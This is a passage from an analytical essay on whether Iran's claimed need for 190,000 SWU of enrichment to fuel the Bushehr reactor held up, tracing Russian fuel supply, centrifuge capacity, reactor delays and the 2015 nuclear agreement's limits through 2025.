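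Iran could also have argued for planning around better fuel, since its claim concerned the years after 2021. World Nuclear News' *Iran's Bushehr I changes to TVS-2M fuel* (2018) reports that Iran and its Russian supplier, TVEL, agreed that year to switch the reactor to a newer type of assembly, with deliveries from 2020. The new assemblies hold more uranium. Papi, Khoshahval and colleagues, in *Fuel with advanced burnable absorbers design for the BNPP reactor core*, add that the fuel is generally more enriched, and calculate that a first load would last 365 days instead of 292. A reload of this fuel takes more separative work, but the operators need one less often. Tianwan planned to use the same fuel for 18-month cycles with 480 days at full power. That is 320 days a year instead of 300, so its reactors would produce only about 7 percent more energy a year.

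Holdren gives the highest estimate of any Western expert, around 150,000 SWU for Bushehr. He bases it on a large modern reactor that takes 20 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 5 percent, with tails of 0.3 percent. He rounds natural uranium to 0.7 percent, and using the more exact 0.711 percent lowers his result from 146,000 to 144,000. His figure describes a typical reactor of Bushehr's size rather than Bushehr itself, but he checks it against the American fleet. Its 94 reactors use about 15 million SWU a year, of which a reactor of Bushehr's 915 megawatts would account for about 141,000. An Iranian negotiator could have pointed out that the six powers' experts were allowing Iran a good deal less enrichment for its reactor than American utilities buy for theirs.

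King's College London used Hibbs's figure of 100,000 SWU a year per reactor when it judged 190,000 clearly too high for Bushehr alone and much too low for the five to 20 power reactors Iranian officials had spoken of. Those reactors would need 500,000 to 2 million SWU a year at that rate, so 190,000 was too low for them on any assumptions. It was also too high for Bushehr, but "clearly" is a little strong, because the Iranian figure looks like an honest estimate for a single reactor with one bad input. Assuming a low tails assay and some waste also removes half of the gap between the Iranian figure and Hibbs's.

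François Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Tehran, was less concerned about the discrepancy. In *When Negotiating With Iran, Mind the Russians*, he suggested that Iran might make a quarter to a third of the fuel for three reactors at Bushehr, which would take 90,000 to 120,000 SWU a year. That implies about 360,000 for all three, or 120,000 each. He attributed the difference between his total and Iran's to "different modes of calculation" and did not think it mattered, because a bomb takes no more than 5,000 SWU and any plant with a capacity above 100,000 SWU a year far exceeds that. He was right about breakout, but the interim agreement had made need the test, and the two sides could have checked it. The six powers could have asked Iran for four numbers, three of which it could probably have justified: the tonnes of fuel, its enrichment, the tails assay and the allowance for waste.

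### Centrifuges and floor space

Khamenei's figure of 190,000 SWU would require between 190,000 and about 270,000 IR-1 centrifuges. Hibbs put the number at about 240,000, which corresponds to the output of 0.79 SWU per machine that Lincy and Milhollin derive from production at Natanz. They calculate that Iran would need 126,500 IR-1s to meet the lower estimate of 100,000 SWU.

Iran would therefore have needed four to six plants the size of Natanz to reach 190,000 SWU with IR-1s, and two or three to reach 100,000. Hibbs (2014) points out in *Iran's Centrifuges and Bushehr* that making just a quarter of Bushehr's fuel would take somewhat more capacity than all the centrifuges Iran had in 2014.

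With better centrifuges, Iran would need far fewer of them. To reach 190,000 SWU a year in the existing halls, each centrifuge would have to average 3.8 SWU a year. The IR-2m produces 3.5 to 5, so Natanz might just have reached the target if it were filled with IR-2ms. With the 10-SWU machines that Salehi gave as an example to ISNA, Iran would have needed only 19,000, about as many centrifuges as it had already installed. Salehi also mentioned 24-SWU machines, but Holdren puts the newest centrifuges Iran had in 2025 at only 6 to 10 SWU. The typical machine in American and European plants produces about 50 SWU a year, so 3,800 of them would be enough.

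### Other plants and other reactors

The plant Khamenei wanted would supply a little over one percent of the enrichment that American reactors use. One of China's several centrifuge plants, near Lanzhou, has a capacity of 500,000 SWU a year, according to the WISE Uranium Project. That is enough for four or five reactors like Bushehr.

Research reactors need far less enrichment. The Iranian writers put the Tehran Research Reactor at 830 SWU a year and called the unfinished Arak reactor's needs negligible compared with Bushehr's. King's College London estimates Arak at 1,170 to 2,340 SWU, depending on its final design. According to Iran Watch, Salehi said in July 2014 that the 190,000 figure included both reactors, but the written calculation reached 190,738 for Bushehr alone. The inconsistency hardly matters, because the two reactors together would add less than 2 percent.

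Research reactors need little enrichment because they use little fuel. A 10-megawatt research reactor uses about 45 kilograms a year, compared with 21 tonnes for Bushehr. The centrifuges Iran was running in 2014 could have supplied roughly all the research reactors it had or planned. In every estimate, any enrichment need beyond that was for Bushehr.

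## Whether the need would arise: Russian fuel, Iranian fuel and the reactor plans

Bushehr would need Iranian enrichment only if it stopped getting fuel from Russia. Iran's case assumed that this would happen in 2021, when the supply contract ended. Kimball and Davenport objected that the Iranians were ignoring an older promise by Russia, also documented, to fuel the reactor for as long as it ran.

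### Article 5 and the ten-year contract

In August 1992 Russia and Iran signed an agreement on building a nuclear power plant in Iran. Article 5, which Hibbs quotes, commits Russian organisations to supplying fuel "for the entire lifespan of the nuclear power plant", as finished assemblies. It gives no price, quantity or delivery dates, which the two countries left to commercial contracts. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russian-Iranian Nuclear Cooperation* mentions one early contract, for fuel from a factory in Novosibirsk.

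The fuel contract at issue in 2014 dated from February 2005. The Arms Control Association's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement* reports that the head of Russia's atomic energy agency announced a deal to supply the reactor for ten years. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran* says the deal came two years late because Iran did not want to return used fuel to Russia without payment. Hibbs describes the contract as covering the reactor's first ten years of operation. The reactor started up in May 2011, which would put the contract's expiry in 2021, although Kimball and Davenport put it in 2022.

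Iran therefore had no contract for fuel after about 2021, as it claimed, and Russia had promised in 1992 to keep supplying it, as Kimball and Davenport said. The promise matters more in deciding whether Iran had a need, because as long as Russia kept it, Iran would lose its supply only by choice. But the promise set no price, so its value depended on Russia's willingness to agree on reasonable terms, and Iran had some grounds for doubting foreign suppliers.

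When Russia and Iran signed a further deal on fuel for the Bushehr reactor in 2006, Tehran said its enrichment programme would supply other reactors in the future, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor*. MEED's *Iran receives nuclear fuel from Russia* (2007) reports that when the first Russian fuel arrived in December 2007, the United States and Russia both said Iran now had no reason to enrich. The other reactors had not been built by 2014, which probably explains why Iran's written case relied on Bushehr instead.

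### Eurodif and the research reactor

Before the 1979 revolution, Iran planned to get its enriched uranium from abroad. In 1974 it lent $1.18 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission to help build the Eurodif plant at Tricastin, and it acquired a 10 percent share that entitled it to a tenth of the output. The plant could produce 10.8 million SWU a year, so Iran's tenth would have been more than five times the 190,000 SWU that Khamenei later asked for.

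The revolutionary government cancelled the agreements with Eurodif in 1979 and stopped paying. In 1991, after reviving its nuclear power plans, Iran asked for its share of the uranium, and France refused because of sanctions. France repaid the loan with interest that year, but Iran never received any enriched uranium, and the plant closed in 2012. Iran was partly responsible for receiving no uranium in the 1980s, since it had cancelled the agreements. France's refusal in 1991 is better evidence for Iran's argument, because Iran still owned its share and wanted to use it.

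According to Al-Harby's *Iran's Insistence on Uranium Enrichment*, Iran also lost its supplier of highly enriched fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor when the United States stopped providing it after the revolution, which forced Iran to shut the reactor down for a time. Argentine specialists converted the reactor to run on uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, and Argentina supplied 116 kilograms of it in about 1993.

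By 2009 that fuel had nearly run out, and Iran tried to buy more. Under the proposed deal, Russia would provide the uranium, France would make it into fuel, and Iran would hand over an equivalent amount of its own low-enriched uranium in exchange. The foreign negotiators wanted Iran to send all of its share in one shipment, but Iran preferred several smaller ones, which would let it keep more of its stock for longer. It rejected the terms and made a counter-offer. In February 2010 the Iranian government ordered its engineers to start enriching to almost 20 percent. In May Iran agreed with Brazil and Turkey to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Turkey in return for 120 kilograms of reactor fuel, but this exchange apparently never took place either.

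Iran turned down an offer of fuel, though its officials present the episode as a refusal to sell. They still had a reasonable complaint, because fuel is normally sold for money and the sellers wanted part of Iran's uranium stock. The sellers had a good reason, since the stock could have become bomb material, but their condition meant that Iran could not buy fuel for a small medical reactor without settling part of a much larger dispute.

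Iran's next steps support both sides. Its engineers learned to make the fuel, and by late 2015 they had produced 39 assemblies for the Tehran reactor. But they also enriched far more uranium than the reactor needed. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said in 2011 that Iran could make 5 kilograms a month; he had earlier said the reactor used 1.5 kilograms. That August he confirmed that Iran already had more than the reactor required. Iran kept enriching uranium to the level used in the reactor's fuel until January 2014. The six powers could reasonably fear that a plant built to fuel Bushehr would also enrich more uranium than Bushehr needed.

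### Why enriched uranium is not yet fuel

If Russia had stopped supplying Bushehr, Iran would have needed more than enriched uranium to replace the fuel. Hibbs pointed out in March 2014 that Iran had no licence to make Bushehr's fuel and lacked its chemical and physical specifications, as well as the designs of the assemblies and of the structures that hold them in the core. Iran also had no quality assurance programme for power reactor fuel, which a manufacturer uses to show that its rods will not leak or swell in use. Salehi had said the previous autumn that a factory for such fuel would soon be fully operational, but a factory would not have provided the missing designs.

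Russia had little reason to help Iran use its own fuel. According to Hibbs, Russia had lost hundreds of millions of dollars building Bushehr and hoped to recover the money by selling fuel. Rosatom, its state nuclear company, was also trying to sell reactors abroad, and an accident with locally made fuel in one of its reactors would have damaged that business. Hibbs concluded that Rosatom would never let Iran load its own fuel without acceptable safety assurances and cover for legal liability.

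"Never let" needs qualifying, because Iran owns the reactor, as Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, said in May 2026 in TASS's *Rosatom to fulfill all obligations to supply spare parts, fuel for Bushehr*, and an Iranian regulator licenses the fuel. Russia's power to stop Iran from loading unapproved fuel came mostly from its staff and spare parts. In 2012 a Russian official said that Bushehr did not have a single Iranian operator. By 2026 Iranians were running the reactor without a permanent Russian presence, but they would still have risked losing Russian parts and technical support if they had loaded fuel that Rosatom had not approved.

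A supplier can also agree to share the work of making fuel. China makes fuel assemblies for its Russian-designed VVER-1000 reactors at a plant in Yibin, using Russian components, according to World Nuclear News' *First VVER-1200 fuel delivered to China for Tianwan 7*. The Bangladesh Monitor's *Rosatom supplies VVER-1200 nuclear fuel to China for the first time* adds that the plant works under a licence from TVEL, Rosatom's fuel company. Iran seemed to be moving in this direction in November 2014, when its atomic energy organisation and Rosatom signed a memorandum to work on arrangements for making fuel, or parts of it, in Iran. But this was well short of a licence, and seven years later Iran was still hoping for an agreement.

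Hibbs's objection seriously weakens the case for 190,000 SWU as insurance against a cut-off. If TVEL had stopped delivering, Iran would have had tonnes of enriched uranium but no approved way to use it in the reactor. The objection also makes the American argument about the open market less convincing. Enriched uranium is widely available, but a power reactor takes fuel assemblies made to a particular design, so its owner cannot easily change suppliers. Al-Harby mentions a reserve of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA keeps for its members, but Iran would still have needed someone to make that uranium into assemblies.

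### Bushehr's fuel after 2021

Iran prepared for the end of the contract by ordering more Russian fuel. In June 2017 it signed a contract with TVEL for a reserve supply, according to NTI's *Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant (BNPP)*. World Nuclear News reported that the 2018 agreement to switch the reactor to a newer type of assembly was an addition to the existing supply contract. TVEL planned to deliver the first new assemblies in 2020, only about a year before Iran had expected the contract to run out. Changing the fuel for one or two reloads would have made little sense, so both sides probably expected Russia to continue supplying the reactor.

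The change also showed how much work a new fuel requires. Rosatom's *Iran Buys New Fuel* (2018) explains that Russian engineers would first do the calculations and submit technical documents so that Iran's regulator could license the assemblies. This work was needed even to replace one Russian fuel with another in a Russian reactor. An Iranian fuel would have needed at least as much, and Iran did not have the original design data.

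Fuel for Bushehr's 2020 reload arrived on 29 April that year, despite the Covid pandemic (Iran Watch's *New Nuclear Fuel Supply Reaches the Bushehr Plant* (2020)). In December 2021 Mohammad Eslami, who had succeeded Salehi, said that Iran had talked to Rosatom and hoped to start using Iranian fuel in the reactor, depending on "the plans and contracts we will sign". Sinaiee (2021), in *Iran Tells Russia It Wants To Use Domestic Nuclear Fuel*, asked what would happen to the used fuel. Russia had agreed to take back the fuel it supplied, but it was unclear whether it would also take fuel made in Iran. The United States had dropped its objections to Bushehr in the late 2000s on the grounds that Russia controlled the fuel.

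Russia was still the supplier in 2026. Likhachev said in May that Rosatom supplied the first unit's fuel and would meet all its obligations. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the reactor was running at full capacity that month. It replaces about a third of its fuel each year, so it could not still have been running on the fuel shipped in April 2020.

By then, Russia's supply of fuel to Bushehr had continued through a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and in March strikes hit the premises of Bushehr at least three times, although Rosatom and the Iranians said the plant itself was undamaged, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Kommersant's *«Росатом» намерен довести до 200 число сотрудников на АЭС «Бушер» в Иране* (2026) reports that Rosatom had 639 people at the site before the war. Rosatom evacuated most of them, and only 20 remained in May.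 Iran still shut the reactor down for its yearly maintenance in the autumn, with help from six visiting Russian specialists (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Лихачев* (2026)). It refuelled the reactor and had it back on the grid by 28 November, according to Vesti.ru's *АЭС "Бушер" в Иране подключили к электросети после планового ремонта энергоблока* (2026). Russia almost certainly made the new fuel.

Iran's dependence on one supplier remained a risk. Likhachev said in the spring that the plant held 72 tonnes of fuel, in addition to 210 tonnes of spent fuel. The reactor's core holds about 70 tonnes, so Iran may have had very little in reserve. If so, a long interruption in supply would have stopped the reactor within a year or two. But between 2011 and 2026 Russia kept Bushehr supplied through a pandemic, a collapse in relations between Iran and the West, and air strikes near the reactor.

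The years since 2021 are an imperfect test of Iran's forecast. When Iran ordered the new Russian fuel in 2018, the 2015 agreement limited its enrichment to far below what Bushehr would have needed, so it had no domestic alternative. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began expanding its enrichment beyond the limits in 2019, but it did not use this expansion to prepare for fuelling Bushehr. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, a level the reactor cannot use. In April 2022, Al-Harby put Iran's total stock of enriched uranium at about 3.2 tonnes, while a yearly reload takes about 21 tonnes. Iran was using enrichment to put pressure on the West at the time, so its priorities might have been different if the agreement had held.

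### The plan for 20,000 megawatts

Iran planned to build far more nuclear capacity than Bushehr. In 2005 its parliament set a goal of 20,000 megawatts, slightly below the 23,000 megawatts that the Shah had announced as a target in 1974 so that Iran could export more of its oil and gas. The later goal aroused suspicion, whereas the Shah had set his when Iran was an American ally with a share in a European enrichment plant.

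The economic case for reactors has not changed much. The World Nuclear Association reports that Iran's demand for electricity grows by about 4 percent a year, enough to double it in 18 years. In 2021 gas provided 86 percent of the country's electricity and nuclear power only 1 percent. Bushehr frees about 11 million barrels of oil a year, or the equivalent in gas, for export. Iran therefore had plausible reasons to want reactors, though it may also have had other reasons to want enrichment.

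In 2014 Iranian officials expected to build new reactors quickly. Azernews reported Salehi as saying that Iran would start its second nuclear plant that year, a third two years later and another every two years after that. On that schedule, Iran would have started seven plants between 2014 and the end of 2026. In November 2014 Rosatom and Iran's atomic energy organisation signed a protocol for eight Russian reactors, four at Bushehr and four at a site they had yet to choose. They also signed a contract for the first two, which became Bushehr 2 and 3.

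Work on those two began late. Builders were supposed to start preparing the site by March 2016, but the Iranians asked for a delay, partly to agree on how strong an earthquake the reactors should withstand. Officials laid a foundation stone that September and said the project would take ten years and cost $10 billion. Builders poured the first concrete for Bushehr 2 in November 2019. By December 2021 Eslami was complaining that both reactors were about 23 months behind schedule, and he wanted Rosatom to compensate Iran.

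The table shows how the main projects have turned out. The original date for Bushehr 1 comes from the January 1995 contract, which allowed four and a half years to finish the reactor, according to Ter-oganov's *Russian-Iranian nuclear cooperation*.

| Project | Size (megawatts) | Earlier schedule | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushehr 1 | 915 | Complete in mid-1999 | Running since 2011 |
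| Bushehr 2 | 1,057 | Complete in 2024 | Under construction, with a target of 2029 |
| Bushehr 3 | 1,057 | Complete in 2026 | Under construction, at an earlier stage |
| Darkhovin | 360 | Design complete by 2014 | Site preparation |
| Hormoz | 5,000 in four units | None given | Construction announced in 2024, with no reactor type named |
| Makran coast | 200 in two units | None given | Proposed since 2015 |

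Bushehr was still Iran's only operating nuclear power plant in late November 2026, with two more units under construction, according to Sputnik's *Iran's Bushehr NPP Reconnected to National Grid After Planned Maintenance* (2026). In May, World Nuclear News' *Rosatom continuing work for Iran's Bushehr units 2 and 3* reported that the reactor for unit 2 was more than 60 percent complete and that Rosatom planned to start shipping the unit's main equipment in 2027. That would leave about two years to install and test everything before the 2029 target. Kommersant's statement that work on the third unit would finish in 2026 must be a mistake, since Rosatom was still casting and forging metal for that unit's equipment in May.

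Iran had by then announced more reactors. In September 2025 it signed a memorandum with Rosatom on building small modular reactors. But *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, lists Iran among three countries where Rosatom's newly announced projects had "yet to be formalised". In October 2026 Likhachev said Rosatom would build eight more units in Iran (Press TV's *Rosatom to increase Russian workforce at Iran's Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant* (2026)), the same number the 2014 protocol had promised.

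Iran has lowered its target and then raised it again. In 2022 the atomic energy organisation's twenty-year strategy called for 10,000 megawatts plus the Darkhovin reactor (Kraev, 2022, *Iran / Country Working On Project To Deploy Indigenous Reactor, Says Official*). By 2026 Iran was again aiming for 20,000 megawatts, this time by 2041. Bushehr 1 provides less than 5 percent of that, and the two units under construction would raise the total to about 15 percent. To reach the target, Iran would have to finish another 17 large reactors in fifteen years. Bushehr 2 alone will have taken ten years from first concrete if it meets its current target date.

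### Delays that had nothing to do with bombs

This record does not show that Iran invented its reactor plans to justify enrichment. The German company Siemens began building Bushehr in 1975 and had nearly finished the first unit when the revolution interrupted the work. Iraqi air strikes damaged the plant between 1984 and 1988. After the war Siemens refused to return, under heavy US diplomatic pressure, according to NTI. The Russians who took over had to fit their reactor into an unfinished German building. They approved some 47,000 pieces of old equipment and had to restore missing specifications and manuals for another 11,000. In 2011 a pump from the 1970s failed and delayed the start by several more months.

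Sanctions also made it harder to pay for reactors and fuel. In early 2014 Iran's ambassador in Moscow said Iran would pay for the new units with oil, which was then under sanctions. When sanctions began to ease in 2015, TVEL opened accounts with an Iranian bank that had a branch in Russia, so that fuel and payments would arrive on time (The Hans India, 2015). It is hard to say how many months of delay these payment difficulties caused at Bushehr 2 and 3. The seismic dispute was technical, and Eslami blamed Rosatom for the later delay.

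The war has slowed construction since February 2026, but it cannot explain most of the delay, because Iran had already moved the target date for unit 2 from 2024 to 2029 by September 2024. Rosatom's recovery is still far from complete. It had 180 people at the site in mid-November and planned to increase that to 300 soon, according to RIA Novosti's *Лихачев рассказал об увеличении числа сотрудников "Росатома" на АЭС "Бушер"* (2026). About 2,200 workers from Iranian contractors had returned by May and were reinforcing and concreting unit 2. This effort makes it unlikely that the government wanted the reactor only as an excuse for centrifuges.

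Darkhovin is harder to assess. Iran announced it in 2007 as a reactor of its own design. Officials said in 2012 that the design was finished, announced in December 2022 that construction had begun, and held a ceremony to start site development in October 2023. The IAEA asked for design information, said in 2013 that it had not received any, and asked again in 2024. Sanctions did not prevent Iran from sending inspectors its drawings, though they may have slowed the engineering. The Hormoz plan also needs more explanation. Iran estimated that Hormoz would cost $15 billion for 5,000 megawatts, or about $3 million per megawatt, compared with nearly $5 million per megawatt in its estimate for Bushehr 2 and 3.

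### More reactors did not mean more need

Even if Salehi had built his reactors on time, Iran would not necessarily have needed more enrichment. Under the 2014 protocol, Russia would supply finished fuel assemblies to all eight units for as long as they operated, according to a summary in FAOLEX, a United Nations database of laws. Russia was the only country that had completed a power reactor in Iran, and it sold its reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel. New Russian reactors would therefore not have required Iran to make more fuel.

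Darkhovin was different because it would have no foreign builder to supply fuel under contract. Hibbs warned in 2014 that Iran might play it as a "joker" in the negotiations. Scaled from Bushehr's 100,000 SWU a year, the 360-megawatt reactor would need about 40,000. Iran would still have had to prove that it could make safe fuel, but it would have owned the design and needed no Russian licence. This made Darkhovin a better justification for Iranian enrichment than any other reactor, although it was much smaller than Bushehr and far from certain to be built.

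A large fleet would also have made it harder for Iran to rely on its own uranium. In 2017 the atomic energy organisation estimated that four reactors would require 600 tonnes of natural uranium a year. The 2022 edition of the Red Book puts Iran's recoverable resources at about 8,400 tonnes, well above the figures available in 2014. At that rate, they would last one reactor 56 years, four reactors 14 years and a fleet of 20 less than three years. To run such a fleet without importing enriched fuel, Iran would have to import natural uranium, and in 2017 it was already proposing to buy 950 tonnes from Kazakhstan.

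Iran's forecast for Bushehr was wrong mainly because Russia kept supplying the fuel, and its forecast for the other reactors was wrong because they took much longer to build than officials expected. These errors weaken the argument for building a large enrichment plant early, though they don't prove that the officials were lying in 2014 or that Iran will never need one. Salehi said in 2014 that Iran needed eight years before it could make one year's fuel for Bushehr. Bushehr 2 will have taken ten years from first concrete to operation if it starts in 2029. Iran could therefore probably have waited to begin an enrichment plant until the first concrete was poured for a reactor with no foreign fuel contract, and still have had the fuel in time.

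## How the 2015 agreement settled the question, and what became of the 190,000 figure

The agreement that Iran and the six powers reached in Vienna on 14 July 2015 again left "practical needs" undefined. The preface to E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) describes the agreement's limits as "consistent with practical needs". For the next ten years, apart from some research, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, all at Natanz. These could provide 3,500 to 5,060 SWU a year, less than 3 percent of what Khamenei had said the country needed.

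### Why 5,060 centrifuges

Both sides had moved a long way from their 2014 positions, when the six powers wanted about 1,500 IR-1s and Iran wanted to keep its 10,000 running and build an industrial plant later. The agreement was close to the compromise that Crisis Group and the Arms Control Association had worked out in August 2014, which would have halved Iran's working capacity for three to five years and kept its stock of enriched gas below 200 kilograms. Iran agreed to halve its capacity for ten years and to limit its stock to 300 kilograms.

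Iran's fuel requirements don't explain the limit of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, which was more than the Arak reactor needed and far fewer than Bushehr needed. Under the agreement, Iran would rebuild Arak to run on low-enriched uranium and make the fuel itself after the first load. Glaser and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1,500 SWU a year, so the centrifuges could do two to three times the necessary work. *Iran Deal*, a clause-by-clause commentary from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, estimates that they could make 1,400 to 2,000 kilograms of 3.5 percent uranium hexafluoride a year. The uranium in that gas would be about a twentieth of a normal reload for Bushehr.

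Breakout time fits much better. American officials said they had designed the agreement so that Iran would need at least twelve months to make enough material for a weapon, according to an Associated Press story published by CBS News. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) says the twelve-month figure assumed 5,060 IR-1s, 300 kilograms of gas enriched to 3.5 percent, and no use of the IR-2ms that Iran had put into storage. If Iran reinstalled the IR-2ms, the Institute expected breakout to take seven months. If a bomb requires roughly 5,000 SWU starting from natural uranium, or 1,500 starting from low-enriched uranium, the IR-1s and the stock of gas alone would need ten to fourteen months.

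The cap satisfied "practical needs" in a narrow sense, as long as Russia kept fuelling Bushehr. The parties evidently expected it to, since they exempted Russian fuel assemblies from the limit on Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Without a similar exemption for its own fuel, Iran could not have stored enough enriched uranium for even half of one fuel assembly, and Bushehr's reactor holds 163.

### The plan for the later years

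In return, the limits on Iran would be temporary. Those on enrichment level, stocks and sites would last fifteen years, and the cap on centrifuges would start to loosen after ten. The preface describes a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards a commercial enrichment programme. The parties also agreed to support technical help so that Iranian-made fuel could meet international standards, which would remove one of the obstacles Hibbs had identified in 2014.

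They set the pace in a separate document, a long-term enrichment plan that the agreement required Iran to give the IAEA and keep to. Nobody published the plan, but a diplomat gave it to the Associated Press in July 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security then saw a copy and quoted it section by section. The table is based on those quotations, with dates counted from 16 January 2016, when the agreement took effect. The limits for years 14 and 15 come from the agreement itself, because the plan stops at year 13.

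| Period | Centrifuges | Capacity (SWU a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 10, to January 2026 | 5,060 IR-1s; from the end of year 8, Iran may also make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, without rotors | 3,500 to 5,060 |
| Years 11 to 13, to January 2029 | 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s replace the IR-1s; one full cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s | Rising to about 14,600 |
| Years 14 and 15, to January 2031 | No stated limit on IR-2ms and IR-4s; still at most 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year | No figure |

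The Associated Press and the Institute both date the start of the expansion to 2027, but the agreement took effect in January 2016, so its eleventh year began in January 2026.

The plan limited enrichment capacity rather than the number of machines. If inspectors found that an IR-4 did 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could install 3,500 of them; if it did 5 or more, only 2,500. Both come to about 12,500 SWU a year, and the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades would add about 2,000. The formula did not fully limit capacity, because Iran could still install 2,500 IR-4s if it improved them to 6 SWU each, which would raise their total to 15,000.

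A footnote defined a SWU by the weight of uranium, without which the two sides could have counted differently. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) notes that Iranian officials may quote centrifuge outputs by the weight of uranium hexafluoride, which makes the figures 1.47 times as high. Confusing the two measures may also have inflated Iran's estimate for Bushehr.

By the end of year 13 Iran would have had about three times its starting capacity, and the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that breakout time would fall from twelve months to four. The Associated Press estimated six months or less. State Department spokesman Mark Toner replied that breakout time would fall gradually and not halve by year 11, largely because the limit on stocks lasted until year 15. Toner's and the Institute's positions are compatible, since he was talking about the start of the expansion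 and the Institute about the end, and both they and the Associated Press judged the plan by how fast Iran could make a bomb.

People also disagreed about whose plan it was. The Iran Times (2016) called it a unilateral Iranian document that was not part of the deal. The Institute reported that Iran and the United States had negotiated its contents intensively and that the six powers had approved them. The agreement's wording partly supports both accounts, since it calls the commitments "voluntary" and Iran's own, then says that Iran "will abide by" them. In practice the plan was a negotiated limit that Iran could present at home as its own policy. Even so, Salehi said Iran had asked the IAEA not to disclose it, according to Tasnim's *Iran to Protest Leakage of Data on Long-Term Nuclear Program*. *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security* (Davenport, 2016) reports that the agency denied leaking it.

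### Postponed or set aside

Iranian officials could say that the six powers had recognised the need for industrial enrichment and postponed it. A sentence in the preface refers to a future commercial programme. The Bipartisan Policy Center took it to sum up the whole bargain, in which restrictions would lift over time until Iran had a large nuclear industry. The plan set no limit on how many IR-2ms Iran could build after year 13. The Institute understood that Iran intended to use this freedom to expand its capacity quickly to 100,000 SWU a year, about the amount needed to fuel Bushehr.

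The other reading is that the six powers had set the claim aside. They did not accept 190,000 SWU or any other figure for Iran's future needs. The sentence about a commercial programme is in a paragraph that opens with what "Iran envisions", while in the next paragraph the six powers envision gaining confidence that the programme is peaceful. Iran had said it would need fuel for Bushehr from 2021, yet it accepted a cap until 2026 that ruled out producing it. Even at the end of year 13, Iran would have had about 15 percent of the capacity needed to fuel that one reactor.

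The text fits a mixture of the two. The six powers accepted that Iran's programme would grow without accepting that Iran needed it to. The limits ended on fixed dates, whether or not Iran had by then built a reactor that lacked fuel. Several compromise proposals in 2014 had made growth depend on some evidence of need, but the negotiators dropped that condition. Iran would not have to prove a need in 2029, and the six powers would by then have had about thirteen years of Iranian restraint.

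### A target for year fifteen

Khamenei approved the agreement with conditions. In a letter to Rouhani of 21 October 2015, reproduced in full in The Iran Primer's *Khamenei Approves Nuclear Deal*, he told the government to draw up a fifteen-year plan for the nuclear industry "for the final objective of 190,000 SWU". The Supreme National Security Council was to review the plan. A year earlier, his website had listed 190,000 SWU among the conditions for signing any agreement. In the letter, it became a goal for about the time when the last main limits on enrichment would end.

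MEMRI, a Washington institute that translates Middle Eastern media, argued that this condition nullified the agreement's aim of reducing Iran's enrichment capacity. It read the letter as an order to start expanding at once. But Khamenei asked for a plan and "necessary preparations", and Iran could draw up a plan without breaking any limit. The letter more strongly suggests that he regarded the limits as a pause in expansion.

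Salehi had already said in July 2015, according to IranWire, that he expected Iran to speed up its expansion after year 13 and reach 190,000 SWU by year 15, or perhaps year 14. Some hardliners replied that it would take 40 years under the agreement. Salehi's schedule was extremely optimistic. If Iran had installed every IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuge it could make by the end of year 15, about 1,400 of each, they would have supplied some 27,000 SWU by the Institute's estimates of their output. For the rest, Iran would have had to build around 40,000 more IR-2ms or IR-4s in two years. The hardliners' estimate was closer, since at the pace set for years 11 to 13 the remaining growth would have taken about 50 years.

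Khamenei revived the figure after President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018. On 4 June he ordered the atomic energy organisation to make arrangements for 190,000 SWU "in the framework provided by the JCPOA", according to The Iran Primer. In the same speech, four years after he first gave the figure, he still described nuclear activities as something "which we will certainly need in the future", in the translation carried by Al-Monitor (2018).

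The order changed little at first because the agreement still limited Iran to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, so Iran could only prepare to expand enrichment. Salehi announced a new hall for assembling centrifuges but stressed that this did not mean assembling them. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Salehi's organisation, said Iran had always been due to reach at least 190,000 SWU by the end of a fifteen-year plan, had expected to reach 250,000, and would now go faster. The French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, called the move unwelcome but said it remained fully within the agreement.

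Salehi's estimates of how fast Iran could reach the target varied that month. In Tasnim's *Iran Can Reach 190,000-SWU Enrichment Capacity in Less than 2 Years*, he said it would take one and a half to two years if the agreement collapsed. Then, according to Tasnim's *Iran Nuclear Chief* (2018), he said Iran could reach 180,000 SWU in ten months while still complying with the agreement. That was impossible, because the agreement did not allow Iran to install any more production centrifuges before 2026. The Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper, quoted him as saying that 60,000 machines, apparently sixth-generation IR-6s, would do it in ten months, which would have required Iran to finish about 200 centrifuges a day. His figures are also inconsistent, since 60,000 IR-6s would produce about twice 190,000 SWU. The statements make more sense as a warning to the European governments then trying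 to save the agreement than as a production schedule.

### What Iran had by June 2025

Iran began to drop its nuclear commitments under the agreement step by step in May 2019 and stopped carrying them out altogether in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In November 2019 Salehi said Iran had raised its capacity from about 6,000 SWU to 9,000 and could reach 20,000 within a month (Tasnim's *Iran Able to Reach 20,000-SWU Enrichment Capacity in A Month*). Four and a half years later, in May 2024, the centrifuges enriching uranium could still do only about 19,000 SWU a year, the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) estimated.

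Most of the growth came in the following year. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) put Iran's installed capacity in February 2025 at 58,763 SWU a year. Iran Watch lists how many machines of each model inspectors had reported by late May, just before Israel and the United States attacked the enrichment plants. Multiplying each count by Iran Watch's estimate of output per machine gives the last row of the table.

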